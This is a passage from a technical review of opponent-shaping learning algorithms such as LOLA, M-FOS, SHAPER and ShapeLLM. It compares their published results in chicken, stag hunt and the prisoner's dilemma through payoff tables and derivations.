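Using the same payoffs and a high look-ahead rate, Willi and colleagues found that Taylor LOLA and SOS crashed, but exact LOLA, COLA, higher-order LOLA and competitive gradient descent swerved. Lu and colleagues write LOLA's update in the exact form, so the LOLA that crashed in their experiment appears to be the exact version, which swerved in Willi and colleagues' experiment.

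The payoffs can't explain the difference, since they are identical. Both papers also draw the starting log-odds from a standard normal distribution. Willi and colleagues plot chicken's updates with one parameter per driver, which fits a single round, and Lu and colleagues probably used a single round too. But Lu and colleagues used a step size of 1, while the learning curves of Willi and colleagues are for step sizes of 0.04 and 0.5.

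A calculation can show whether the step size is enough to explain the crashes. If the drivers swerve with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the first driver's value is

$$V_1=-100+99p+101q-100pq.$$

If both drivers start with a 50% chance of swerving, and the step size and look-ahead rate are both 1, one update of exact LOLA lowers a driver's log-odds of swerving by 0.25, which reduces the probability to 44%. The original Taylor rule lowers the log-odds by 67, after which the driver will never swerve again in practice. Only the Taylor rule fits the observation that LOLA went straight with high probability after one update.

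The size of the published score also fits the Taylor rule. The score implies crashes in 86% of rounds. With random starting policies, the first Taylor update points both drivers towards going straight in about 87% of pairs. Most of these pairs would then be stuck, because the gradient is almost zero at such extreme log-odds.

Exact LOLA behaves differently even at a rate of 1. For example, when the drivers start from log-odds of 0.5 and −0.5, both drift towards going straight and crash often for roughly the first 20 updates, until one abruptly gives way. Their average payoff over 100 updates would be nearer −15 than −86.

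The most likely explanation is therefore that Lu and colleagues ran the Taylor rule, although their paper gives the exact rule. If so, the two papers agree. This assumes the game lasted a single round. If the drivers in that experiment could remember earlier rounds, the calculation doesn't apply and the disagreement remains.

The word "swerve" may also mislead, because with these payoffs an average of zero could mean either that both drivers swerve or that one always gives way to the other. The second is more likely for exact LOLA, because it drifts towards going straight.

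### Why SOS crashes and competitive gradient descent does not

SOS was supposed to correct LOLA's instability, so its crashes are surprising. The straight-line approximation behind Taylor LOLA's errors may explain them too. From even odds, at a look-ahead rate of 0.5, the approximation puts the other driver's chance of swerving after a naive step at 203%, which makes going straight look extremely profitable.

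LookAhead, the rule without a shaping term, uses the same linear approximation and lowers the driver's log-odds of swerving by 13. SOS chooses a point between LookAhead and LOLA, and here both lead to a crash. Competitive gradient descent also uses a linear approximation, but it accounts for both drivers updating at once. From the same start, it raises each driver's log-odds of swerving by about 1.5.

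The results don't support the idea that inconsistent predictions cause the crashes. Willi and colleagues measured these consistency losses at a rate of 0.5:

| Method | Consistency loss | Outcome at a high look-ahead rate |
|---|---|---|
| COLA | 0.03 | Swerves |
| SOS | 475 | Crashes |
| LOLA, exact form | 643 | Swerves |
| Competitive gradient descent | 2,330 | Swerves |
| Fourth-order LOLA | 4,320 | Swerves |

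SOS had the second-lowest loss and still crashed, while three much less consistent methods avoided a crash. COLA's good result in chicken therefore isn't evidence that consistency prevented a crash.

Adding LOLA's term to a learner doesn't always make it aggressive. Phan tested planning algorithms in a version of chicken where the payoff for a crash is -10. The algorithms mostly swerved with or without the term, though some went straight when the other driver was likely to swerve.

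### When a win destroys payoff

A driver who wins at chicken takes payoff from the other driver. Whether the win also reduces the total depends on the matrix:

| Total payoff | Both swerve | One swerves | Crash | Two naive learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | −200 | 0 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 4 | 4 | −10 | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 6 | 5 | 0 | About 5 |

In the first two versions, the winner gets one point more and the loser one point less than if both had swerved, so these games are as competitive as matching pennies as long as nobody crashes. Two naive learners already earn the highest possible total, so no shaper can make both players better off.

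In the third version, the winner gains one point compared with mutual swerving and the loser loses two, so each win lowers the combined payoff by one point. Naive pairs also settle with one driver giving way, so compared with that baseline, a shaper's win only transfers payoff from one driver to the other. A shaper that got both drivers to swerve could raise each one's average from 2.5 to 3. This is the only one of the three versions where both drivers can gain.

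The matrix also determines whether tit-for-tat can keep both drivers swerving. In all three versions, a driver who goes straight once against tit-for-tat gains one point in that round. If it then returns to swerving, the other driver goes straight in the next round, and the first driver loses two points with the payoffs of Lee and colleagues but only one in the first two versions. Because later rounds are discounted, the two-point loss deters the driver only if $\gamma$ is above one half, and the one-point loss never does. To deter the driver in the first two versions, the punishment would have to last longer or carry a real risk of crashing.

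### A language model that always gets its way

With ShapeLLM, Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained almost the largest one-sided gain that their payoff matrix allows. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the naive learner 1.01, compared with a baseline of 2.00 each, so the shaper gained about as much as the learner lost. Early in training, the shaper began to swerve much less often, and the learner gave way.

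The shaper also won against opponents with different starting policies:

| Opponent's initial chance of swerving | Shaper | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|
| About 75% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| About 50% | 2.99 | 1.01 |
| About 25% | 2.95 | 1.05 |

One of these opponents was the relabelled learner that had beaten the better-informed naive player in every run. ShapeLLM beat this learner, so neither the extra information nor a favourable start explains the result.

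Slow learning might explain the shaper's win. The naive learner had ten times the shaper's learning rate and updated five times as often. In chicken, a driver whose policy barely changes poses a threat whether or not it has learned to make one. With these payoffs, a fast learner does better by swerving if the other driver goes straight more than 14% of the time. Once the fast learner swerves, the other driver's gradient favours going straight, even if that driver is naive. A slow naive learner could therefore win without taking its opponent's learning into account.

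The experiment compared the shaper with naive players that learned at the normal speed, so it can't separate these explanations. A naive learner slowed to the shaper's pace would be a better control. The objection is weaker for the prisoner's dilemma, where a player that defects at a steady rate teaches its opponent to defect.

### The tournament

The table shows average rewards per round in the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, where each player gets 0 for a crash and 3 if both swerve. Each entry is the row player's reward against the column player.

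| | Reciprocator | Naive | DUOS | LOLA | SHAPER | POLA | M-FOS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | – | 2.69 | 1.83 | 2.36 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| Naive | 2.08 | – | 1.74 | 2.34 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.98 | 1.53 |
| DUOS | 2.48 | 3.51 | – | 2.44 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
| LOLA | 2.65 | 3.18 | 2.54 | – | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 1.49 |
| SHAPER | 3.29 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 0.23 | – | 0.11 | 0.26 | 1.35 |
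| POLA | 2.83 | 3.87 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.03 | – | 0.09 | 1.34 |
| M-FOS | 3.23 | 3.91 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.15 | – | 1.34 |

SHAPER, M-FOS and POLA's version each earned about 3.9 against the naive learner, close to the maximum of 4. SHAPER and M-FOS must have gone straight almost all the time. A driver who goes straight earns 4 if the other swerves, while the other earns 1, and both earn 0 if they crash, so a driver who always goes straight earns four times as much in total as the other. SHAPER earned 3.92 to the naive learner's 0.98, and M-FOS earned 3.91 to 0.98. A fixed program that always went straight would have done about as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, DUOS got the naive learner to cooperate only because it kept changing its policy.

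None of these three reached 0.3 against one another. The two players' payoffs add up to at least 5 in any round without a crash. M-FOS and SHAPER together averaged only 0.32 per round, so they crashed in at least 93% of their rounds. Either could have guaranteed itself at least 1 per round by always swerving. Both had trained only against naive learners, so neither had met an opponent that wouldn't yield. Lee and colleagues suggest that this training is why they crash.

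They did no better against copies of themselves. If the worst self-play pair crashed in nearly every round, the published scale implies that M-FOS and POLA's version each earned about 0.2 per round and SHAPER earned close to 0. Two naive learners earned about 2.5 each, and two copies of DUOS earned 2.92. LOLA's version earned about 1.5, so it crashed often, but much less than the original LOLA in self-play.

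Reciprocator finished first, and the naive learner finished second even though all six rivals outscored it head to head. Both shaped others little but yielded to opponents that wouldn't. When Lee and colleagues added SHAPER to the tournament, every other player's average fell. The naive learner's fell least, from 1.64 to 1.53, because it lost only the points a player gives up by yielding. DUOS, which was less willing to yield, fell from 1.81 to 1.52.

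Of the gradient-based shapers, LOLA exploited the naive learner least, as in the prisoner's dilemma. LOLA earned 3.18 and the naive learner earned 2.34, only a little below the baseline. Their total of 5.52 is above the naive pair's 5, so they must have swerved together in many rounds.

### Yielding or refusing

DUOS played this tournament with the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, and it mostly went straight against opponents who also went straight. This may carry over from training, since the best reply to defection in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect. The rule takes the payoff matrix as an input, but the matrix never changed during training, so DUOS could not learn that the best reply can differ in other games.

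Lee and colleagues also trained a version of DUOS on chicken itself, which learned to yield. They entered each version in turn against the same five opponents, without SHAPER:

| | Refuses (learned in the prisoner's dilemma) | Yields (learned in chicken) |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS's reward against M-FOS | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| M-FOS's reward against DUOS | 0.30 | 3.87 |
| DUOS's tournament score | 1.81 | 2.11 |
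| DUOS's rank out of six | 1 | 3 |
| DUOS's reward in self-play | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| DUOS's exploitability | 0.02 | 0.89 |

Yielding raised DUOS's reward against M-FOS by 0.87 and M-FOS's by 3.57, because the two stopped crashing. DUOS's tournament score rose too, but its rank fell from first to third because M-FOS's score rose from 1.60 to 2.31 and that of POLA's version from 1.60 to 2.20. A player should therefore prefer to yield here unless it cares only about rank.

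Exploitability is a reason to refuse regardless of rank. As in the prisoner's dilemma, it measures how much more a specially trained exploiter earns than tit-for-tat. Against the yielding rule, tit-for-tat should earn about 3, because both drivers swerve, while a driver who always makes DUOS give way earns close to 4. The yielding rule's exploitability of 0.89 is nearly all of that difference. Against the refusing rule, the exploiter earned barely more than tit-for-tat.

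Refusing helps only if the opponent can learn from it. M-FOS can change its policy between matches, but the network that chooses those policies had finished training, so M-FOS couldn't learn that going straight against DUOS was a mistake, however often DUOS refused. Refusing had mixed results against the other four opponents, which learn during play. The refusing version of DUOS earned 2.44 against LOLA's version but only 0.51 against POLA's. Refusing is most useful against opponents that quickly learn to stop going straight, or whose designers can retrain them.

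Suppose that an adaptable opponent learns to swerve against a driver who refuses to, so that DUOS scores about 3 points per round, but goes straight against one who yields, leaving DUOS with about 1. Refusing then gains DUOS 2 points per round against an adaptable opponent and loses 0.87 against one like M-FOS. On these assumptions, refusing scores higher on average if more than about 30% of opponents can adapt. The threshold would be higher if opponents took a long time to learn, because DUOS would keep crashing in the meantime, and much higher if each crash lost DUOS 100 points instead of scoring zero.

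Refusing doesn't prevent DUOS from cooperating with its own copies. Both versions earned about 2.9 in self-play, close to the 3 that each driver gets when both always swerve. In a third version, trained only against itself, both copies were always swerving within 12 matches. Because the copies shared credit during training, neither could gain by threatening the other.

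## Stag hunt: the shaper's gain is usually shared

In the stag hunt, a hunter gets the best payoff, 4, only if its partner gets 4 too, whereas a shaper in chicken gets its best payoff when the other driver gives way. The usual failure in the stag hunt is that both hunters settle for hare, and a shaper that prevents this helps its partner as much as itself.

### How sure a hunter has to be

Suppose that a hunter's partner hunts stag with probability $p$, and that two hunters who both choose hare get $h$ each. Hunting stag earns $4p$ on average and hunting hare earns $3p+h(1-p)$, so stag pays more when

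$$p>\frac{h}{1+h}.$$

If a hare is always worth 3, hunting stag is the better choice only when the partner hunts stag more than three quarters of the time. The matrix used for ShapeLLM gives each player only 1 when both hunt hare, which lowers the threshold to one half. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also gives 1 each when both hunt hare, but a player who hunts stag alone loses 10 points, which raises the threshold to 11/12.

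In the single-round game, two naive learners that adjust their probabilities in very small steps both end up hunting stag if their starting probabilities of doing so average more than the threshold. The last column gives the share of random starts that meet this condition.

| Payoffs | Threshold | Starts that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 3, 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 4, 0, 3, 3 | 75% | 12.5% |
| 4, −10, 3, 1 | 92% | 1.4% |

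Hunting stag together gives each player a payoff of 4 in all three versions. Naive learners end up hunting hare because of what a player loses by hunting stag alone.

### Why a shaper has little to extract

A hunter can outscore its partner only by hunting hare against the partner's stag, which costs the hunter one point and the partner four. No other outcome costs the partner more for each point the shaper gives up, so a shaper that averages $V_1$ leaves its partner with at least

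$$V_2\ge 4-4(4-V_1)=4V_1-12.$$

A shaper that averages 3.9, for example, leaves its partner at least 3.6, whether two hares are worth 1 or 3.

The guarantee doesn't hold at lower scores. If two naive learners would have settled on hare for 1 each, a shaper could triple its payoff to 3 by hunting hare while its partner kept hunting stag and got 0. Only the shaper would gain, though it would do better still by hunting stag too.

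### ShapeLLM finds the stag

Garcia Segura and colleagues found that nine of ten naive pairs settled on hare and one on stag, which gives the reported average payoff of 1.30. When a shaper replaced one of the naive learners, both players averaged 3.96, so they must have hunted stag together in at least 98% of rounds.

The same algorithm left a naive learner with 0.10 in the prisoner's dilemma, so it has no built-in tendency to share. Garcia Segura and colleagues also trained it in a version of that game where mutual cooperation paid the shaper 6 instead of 3 and the naive learner's payoffs were unchanged. Pairs of naive learners still defected and earned 1 each. The shaper averaged 5.88 and its partner 2.86, close to the 6 and 3 of steady cooperation. Cooperation is harder to reach here than in the stag hunt, because the naive learner can gain a point by defecting against a cooperator, while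 neither player gains by leaving a joint stag hunt.

As in chicken, the shaper's slow learning might explain the stag hunt result. Its learning rate was about a seventeenth of the naive learner's, and a slow learner that happens to start by hunting stag more than half the time would draw a fast one towards stag. In the other three games, Garcia Segura and colleagues varied the partner's opening behaviour and gave a naive learner the running count of past moves, but they did neither in stag hunt.

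### The tournament

Lee and colleagues obtained the following average rewards per round. Each entry is the row player's reward against the column player.

| | M-FOS | POLA | SHAPER | LOLA | DUOS | Naive | Reciprocator | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | – | 3.89 | 3.97 | 3.77 | 3.57 | 3.93 | 2.91 | 3.67 |
| POLA | 3.92 | – | 3.93 | 3.53 | 3.57 | 3.76 | 2.91 | 3.60 |
| SHAPER | 3.97 | 3.91 | – | 3.63 | 3.34 | 3.82 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
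| LOLA | 3.83 | 3.51 | 3.68 | – | 3.47 | 3.74 | 3.07 | 3.55 |
| DUOS | 3.71 | 3.63 | 3.46 | 3.56 | – | 3.36 | 2.81 | 3.42 |
| Naive | 3.94 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 3.73 | 2.49 | – | 2.26 | 3.34 |
| Reciprocator | 3.33 | 2.95 | 3.12 | 3.15 | 2.06 | 1.92 | – | 2.76 |

M-FOS earned 3.93 with the naive learner, which earned 3.94. LOLA's version earned 3.74 to the naive learner's 3.73, and POLA's version earned 3.76 to 3.75. Two naive learners playing each other probably earned between 2.5 and 2.8 each. This estimate comes from the published self-play scale and assumes that SHAPER's copies averaged at least 3.95. Both players therefore gained in all three pairings, by almost equal amounts.

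The shapers also did well with one another in stag hunt, where M-FOS and SHAPER earned 3.97 each. In chicken, they nearly always crashed into each other because they had learned to go straight when playing naive learners. Hunting stag works just as well with another shaper as with a naive learner.

### Winning the pairing and losing the tournament

The tournament ranks players by reward, not by their margin over opponents. M-FOS came first without outscoring any opponent, while DUOS came fifth despite outscoring all six of its opponents in every training run. A player that hunts hare while its opponent hunts stag outscores that opponent, but earns one point less than if both had hunted stag.

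Two players score the same in rounds where both choose the same prey, so the gap between their published scores is three times the difference between how often each hunted hare while the other hunted stag. DUOS led the naive learner by 0.87, so it hunted hare against the learner's stag in at least 29% of rounds. It led M-FOS by 0.14, which corresponds to a difference of about 5% of rounds. The naive learner scored 2.49 with DUOS, which is no better than its estimated baseline and probably a little worse, so DUOS may have been the only one to gain in this pairing.

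DUOS was using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting against a cooperator pays. Lee and colleagues also trained a version on the stag hunt and entered each version in turn in a field without SHAPER:

| | Trained on the prisoner's dilemma | Trained on the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament score | 3.42 | 3.67 |
| Rank out of six | 4 | 2 |
| Reward against M-FOS | 3.71 | 3.93 |
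| Lead over M-FOS | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Reward in self-play | 3.80 | 3.91 |

The new version nearly gave up its lead over M-FOS and earned more. M-FOS gained too, from about 3.57 to 3.91.

Slow learning explains little of the original rule's poor result. The rule started slowly, averaging 3.05 over ten matches, but the version trained on the stag hunt can't change its log-odds any faster and still averaged 3.67. The extra training against exploiters may have helped the original rule a little. With SHAPER in the field, it scored 3.24 before that training and 3.42 after, but five training runs are too few to rule out chance.

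Reciprocator came last even though it outscored M-FOS, SHAPER and the versions of LOLA and POLA. Every other entrant had its worst result against Reciprocator. Reciprocator's bonus for repaying its partner's behaviour may explain this, because it can punish a partner for hunting hare only by hunting hare too. It did worst with the naive learner, and both earned less than two naive learners do when paired with each other.

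### Would any competent learner do as well?

The naive learner averaged 3.34, only 0.33 less than M-FOS. This could suggest that shaping makes little difference in the stag hunt and that any competent learner will learn to hunt stag.

The self-play scores contradict this. On the scale from 0 to 1, SHAPER scored 1.000, M-FOS 0.970 and DUOS 0.883, but the naive learner scored only 0.101. In the tournament, the naive learner never had to coordinate with a partner that learned in the same way, and much of its score of 3.34 was due to its partners.

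A fixed program that always hunts stag is a tougher comparison for the shapers. Suppose that such a program meets the tournament's naive learner, which starts at even odds in every state. Stag earns the learner one point more than hare. After the opening round, the learner visits only the two states in which its partner has just hunted stag, each with a discounted weight of 0.48. Its first update therefore raises its log-odds of hunting stag in each of them by

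$$25\times0.48\times0.25\times1=3,$$

which takes the probability from 50% to 95%. The program loses about two points per round in the first match and little after that, so it would average about 3.9 over 50 matches. M-FOS did no better, and its 3.93 is not evidence of a sophisticated strategy.

Balaguer, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind found similar evidence in *The Good Shepherd* (2022). They trained a fixed policy to earn as much as possible while a naive learner adapted to it over 50 updates. They compared it with LOLA and with simple strategies such as tit-for-tat and always cooperating, in 12 symmetric games with two actions. These games cover every way to rank four different payoffs if the names of the actions don't matter, so one of them is a stag hunt. The trained policy beat the best alternative in the prisoner's dilemma and matched it in the other 11 games.

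To learn to hunt stag, a naive learner needs a partner that keeps hunting stag while the learner is still undecided. Another naive learner often won't do this, but the partner doesn't have to be a shaper. A fixed program that always hunts stag is enough, though it would earn 0 forever with a partner that never stopped hunting hare.

### When shapers settle for hare

Shaping can also produce no gain. In the version where a lone stag hunter loses 10, Qiao and colleagues ran LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent in self-play for a single round. All three averaged 0.90, slightly less than the 1 each player gets when both hunt hare. The 0.10 shortfall is about what the players would lose if each still hunted stag 1% of the time.

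LOLA's look-ahead rate was probably too low for its extra term to reverse the naive gradient. At even odds, the naive gradient in this version is −5. At a rate of 0.1, Qiao and colleagues' typical setting, the shaping term adds 9.6 and the term that Foerster and colleagues dropped subtracts 6, so the total is −1.4 and LOLA still moves towards hare. With log-odds as parameters, the two extra terms are a sixteenth as large relative to the naive gradient, and the total is about −4.8 on the same scale.

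Qiao and colleagues propose a different remedy, preference-based opponent shaping (PBOS). Each player maximises its own payoff plus $c$ times its partner's, and adjusts $c$ as it learns. With these payoffs, the partner must hunt stag with a probability above

$$\frac{11-2c}{12(1+c)}$$

before the player's own gradient favours stag. This is 11/12 at $c=0$ and 3/8 at $c=1$. From $c=5.5$ upwards, the player moves towards stag whatever its partner does. Two PBOS learners ended up with $c$ at about 9.2 and earned 3.99 each. With $c$ fixed at 1, pairs earned 3.89, so valuing the partner's payoff is enough for most of the gain, even if the players never learn how much to value it.

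When paired with LOLA, SOS or competitive gradient descent, PBOS learned a negative $c$ and settled on hare instead of leading them to stag. Those methods have no preference parameter for PBOS to influence, and hunting stag alone loses too much reward to continue for long.

Larger groups change the incentives. In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested SHAPER in stag hunts with three to five players, where everyone shares the catch but hunting stag lowers the hunter's own payoff. In the three-player game, each player gets 3 if all hunt stag. If one stays away, it gets 4 and the two hunters get 1 each, so a player can now gain by exploiting the others.

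With three players, a single SHAPER did exploit its naive partners. When two of the three players were SHAPERs, they coordinated, with one hunting and the other staying away. Coordination failed in larger groups and with more SHAPERs, and adding SHAPERs did not raise the group's total payoff. The equal gains in the two-player game therefore depend on that game's payoffs, under which exploiting the other player also lowers the exploiter's own payoff.

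### COLA and Advantage Alignment

Neither COLA nor Advantage Alignment has a published stag hunt result. Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment for language models in the prisoner's dilemma and in two games called Split and Trust-and-Split. The formulas still allow some predictions for the payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1.

For COLA, take a single round with probabilities as parameters. At even odds, the linear solution of its consistency equations moves each hunter towards stag by

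$$\frac{6\alpha^2}{(1-8\alpha^2)(1-2\alpha)},$$

provided that $\alpha$ is below about 0.35. At $\alpha=0.1$ this is 0.08, compared with 0.06 for LOLA. For two LOLA learners at this rate to reach stag, their starting probabilities have to add up to more than 0.5, instead of 1 for naive learners. For two COLA learners, the sum has to exceed 0.46. COLA should therefore find the stag about as often as LOLA does, if its networks learn this solution.

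Advantage Alignment should also reach stag when both hunters start at even odds in the repeated game. Stag and hare then earn the same, so the extra term determines the direction of learning, however small $\beta$ is. It pushes each hunter to copy its partner's last choice. Once both do this, opening with stag against a partner that opens at random averages 2.75 per round, while opening with hare averages 1.25. The ordinary gradient therefore leads both to open with stag. But two hunters who already hunt hare in every round would keep doing so, as permanent defectors keep defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

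## Mutual and one-sided gains across the four games

A shaper can help a naive learner in one game and harm it in another, and two shapers can have opposite effects on the same learner in the same game. These differences could come from the game's payoffs, the algorithm or the opponent. Readers can test each explanation against the published scores after subtracting the baseline.

### Changes from the naive baseline

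The table shows how much each player's average score changes when a shaper replaces one of two naive learners. The ShapeLLM results come from Garcia Segura and colleagues. The other results come from Lu and colleagues, who trained M-FOS both with PPO and with a genetic algorithm (GA).

| Game | Shaper | Shaper's change | Learner's change | Change in total | Share of possible increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
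| Matching pennies | M-FOS (PPO) | +0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | – |
| Matching pennies | LOLA | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | – |
| Matching pennies | ShapeLLM | +0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | – |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS (PPO) | +1.47 | −0.16 | +1.31 | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-FOS (GA) | +1.23 | +0.29 | +1.52 | 78% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | M-MAML | +0.73 | +0.70 | +1.43 | 73% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | LOLA | +0.68 | +0.46 | +1.14 | 58% |
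| Prisoner's dilemma | ShapeLLM | +2.96 | −0.90 | +2.06 | 52% |
| Chicken | M-FOS (PPO) | +0.97 | −1.03 | −0.06 | – |
| Chicken | LOLA | +0.94 | −0.97 | −0.03 | – |
| Chicken | ShapeLLM | +0.98 | −0.99 | −0.01 | – |
| Stag hunt | ShapeLLM | +2.66 | +2.66 | +5.32 | 99% |

The two experiments use different payoffs, so ShapeLLM's +2.96 in the prisoner's dilemma can't be compared directly with M-FOS's +1.47. The signs can be compared, and so can the last column, which divides the change in the players' total by the largest increase the payoffs allow. For example, in the prisoner's dilemma of Lu and colleagues, two naive learners earn a total of −3.96 and two cooperators earn −2, so the total can rise by 1.96. LOLA raised it by 1.14, or 58% of that. A dash means the total can't rise above the baseline.

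M-FOS trained with PPO raised the total payoff more than LOLA did, but left the learner worse off. In both versions of the prisoner's dilemma in the table, when one player always defects and the other always cooperates, the total payoff is halfway between the mutual-defection total and the maximum. ShapeLLM's total was only slightly higher than that.

### How far the game decides

Every shaper has the same kind of effect in matching pennies and in the two versions of chicken in the table, because any gain for the shaper has to come from the learner. Matching pennies is zero-sum, and in these versions of chicken, naive pairs already earn the highest possible total.

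In the most direct test, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's change went from −0.90 to +1.86. They also retuned the shaper, but its objective was still its own reward.

Lee and colleagues' tournament is a broader test because five shapers face the same kind of naive learner in all four games. The table shows the change in the learner's payoff from the estimated baselines, which are 0 in matching pennies, 1.1 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.5 in chicken and between 2.5 and 2.8 in the stag hunt. The LOLA and POLA results are for the tournament's versions of those algorithms.

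| Shaper | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUOS | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.3 to 0 |
| M-FOS | −0.5 | About 0 | −1.5 | At least +1.1 |
| POLA | 0 | +0.2 | −1.5 | At least +0.9 |
| SHAPER | −0.1 | +0.5 | −1.5 | At least +1.0 |
| LOLA | 0 | +1.5 | −0.2 | At least +0.9 |

The learner lost in chicken against all five shapers, even though both drivers could gain half a point in this version of the game. It gained in the stag hunt with four of the five, and the exception, DUOS, was using a rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma. So the game predicts fairly well whether the learner gains or loses, except in the prisoner's dilemma, where the learner's results range from a small loss to a gain of 1.5.

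### How far the algorithm decides

The algorithm alone does not explain whether the learner gains or loses. With M-FOS, the learner lost 1.5 points per round in chicken but gained more than 1 in the stag hunt. But within the prisoner's dilemma, the algorithm matters a great deal. The learner gained 0.46 with LOLA and lost 0.16 with the PPO version of M-FOS in the same experiment.

When Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with the genetic algorithm instead, the learner gained 0.29. The label "one-sided" therefore applies to a particular trained network, not to M-FOS in general, and training M-FOS again with a different optimiser may give a different result.

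A shaper's own payoff is a better guide to how the naive learner fares. In the tournament's prisoner's dilemma, the more each of the five shapers in the table above earned against the naive learner, the less the learner earned. LOLA earned the least, followed by SHAPER, POLA, M-FOS and DUOS. The same pattern held in chicken, apart from a tie. In the stag hunt, the learner earned more when the shaper did, and both payoffs were highest with M-FOS. Improving a shaper therefore tends to harm a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, and to help it in the stag hunt.

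### Does LOLA share only because it can't take more?

This pattern supports a sceptical reading of LOLA's mutual gains, which is that only its short horizon keeps it from taking more.

Cooijmans and colleagues introduced Meta-Value Learning (MeVa), which changes its policy by small gradient steps, like LOLA. MeVa's steps increase an estimate of its payoffs over many future updates by both players, while LOLA's look only at its payoff after the opponent's next step. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs −1, −3, 0 and −2, MeVa earned −0.55 against a naive learner, which earned −2.00. LOLA earned −1.36 against a naive learner, which earned −1.38.

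MeVa's scores imply that the learner cooperated in about 97% of rounds and MeVa in about 48%. MeVa's score is close to −0.5, the highest a shaper can get if its opponent gets at least −2. LOLA's scores imply that both players cooperated in about 63% of rounds. So a gradient method's gradual updates don't by themselves ensure mutual gains. MeVa also differs from LOLA in predicting its own future learning, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the longer horizon.

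An algorithm can also extract more without a longer horizon, as POLA did in the tournament by optimising more thoroughly. The GA version of M-FOS, by contrast, plans far ahead and still shared the gains, though it earned less than the PPO version.

The objection therefore seems largely right about the cause. The learner still earned more against LOLA than against another naive learner, but LOLA's results are a poor guide to how a naive learner would fare against a stronger algorithm with the same objective. A stronger shaper would share the gains only if something made exploitation unprofitable, such as the payoffs of the stag hunt or an opponent that retaliates.

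### When the opponent is a shaper too

The effect of replacing the naive learner with a second shaper varies in size by game. In the prisoner's dilemma of Lu and colleagues, two LOLA learners each gained 0.89 over the baseline, and two M-FOS learners trained with the self-play curriculum each gained 0.97. In chicken, two LOLA learners each lost almost 86 points per round. The opponent matters less in the tournament's stag hunt, where M-FOS earned between 3.57 and 3.97 with every partner except Reciprocator.

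In the prisoner's dilemma, algorithms that extort naive learners can end up cooperating with each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation. An agent learns to extort by playing naive learners, and its extortion policy rewards the other player for cooperating. When two such agents meet and keep learning, each responds to the reward the other offers for cooperating.

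The simple extortioner described earlier shows how this can work. It cooperates with probability $r$ after the other player has cooperated and never after a defection, so two of them end up defecting. Now let player $i$ cooperate with an extra probability $a_i$ in every round, whatever happened before. Over a long game, the two cooperation rates satisfy

$$x_1=a_1+r\,x_2,\qquad x_2=a_2+r\,x_1.$$

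Solving these equations and putting the result into the payoff formula $V_1=-2-x_1+2x_2$ gives

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial a_1}=\frac{2r-1}{1-r^2}.$$

This is positive whenever $r$ is above one half. With $r=5/7$, it equals 0.875, so each player gains by cooperating more, even if the other never changes. Once both have raised $a_i$ to its maximum of $1-r$, they cooperate in every round. Two players who always defect have $r=0$, which makes the expression −1, so they have no reason to change. In this example, learning to extort makes the later cooperation possible.

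Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tested the mechanism in stages. Their agents were neural networks that read the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, so they could adapt to an opponent during a game without changing their weights.

1. An agent trained against random memory-one policies learned to work out which policy it was facing and to find a good reply during the game.
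2. The experimenters froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They then let two of these extortioners train against each other, and both became more cooperative.

Agents also learned to cooperate when all of this happened at once, with half of their games against another learning agent and half against random policies. They ended in mutual defection if the experimenters removed the random policies or told the agents whom they were facing. Either change removes the need to adapt during a game, and extortion works by exploiting that adaptation. The main results held across ten seeds and two training methods.

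These results seem to conflict with the tournament, where M-FOS and SHAPER extorted naive learners but came close to mutual defection with each other. A likely reason is that their networks had finished training, so neither could learn from the other's policy as the calculation requires. This may not fully explain the conflict, because the extortioners of Weis and colleagues already moved some way towards cooperation within a single game.

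The evidence for the mechanism also comes from overlapping teams at Google, and an outside attempt to reproduce part of it failed. Lee and colleagues rebuilt COALA-PG, the algorithm of Meulemans and colleagues, without access to the original code. Their version learned to shape naive learners, but when they trained it on a mixture of naive learners and other COALA-PG agents, it scored 0.035 on a test with a pass mark of 0.5. The reconstruction may be faulty, and Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation with different training methods, but nobody outside the Google teams has yet confirmed the result.

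Continued learning should also help in chicken, but in a different way. Ordinary gradient steps move the two drivers away from a crash and towards an outcome where one wins and the other loses. Chicken has no counterpart to the equal split that two extortioners reach in the prisoner's dilemma, unless the drivers can reward each other in later rounds.

Estimates of how often two LOLA learners crash differ widely. The original experiment's average of −85.96 corresponds to crashes in about 86% of rounds. Cooijmans and colleagues used the same payoffs but found an average of −1.64, which corresponds to crashes in under 2% of rounds. Their drivers could respond to the previous round, which may not have been possible in the original experiment. Both results are worse than the average for naive pairs.

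### Would another baseline change the labels?

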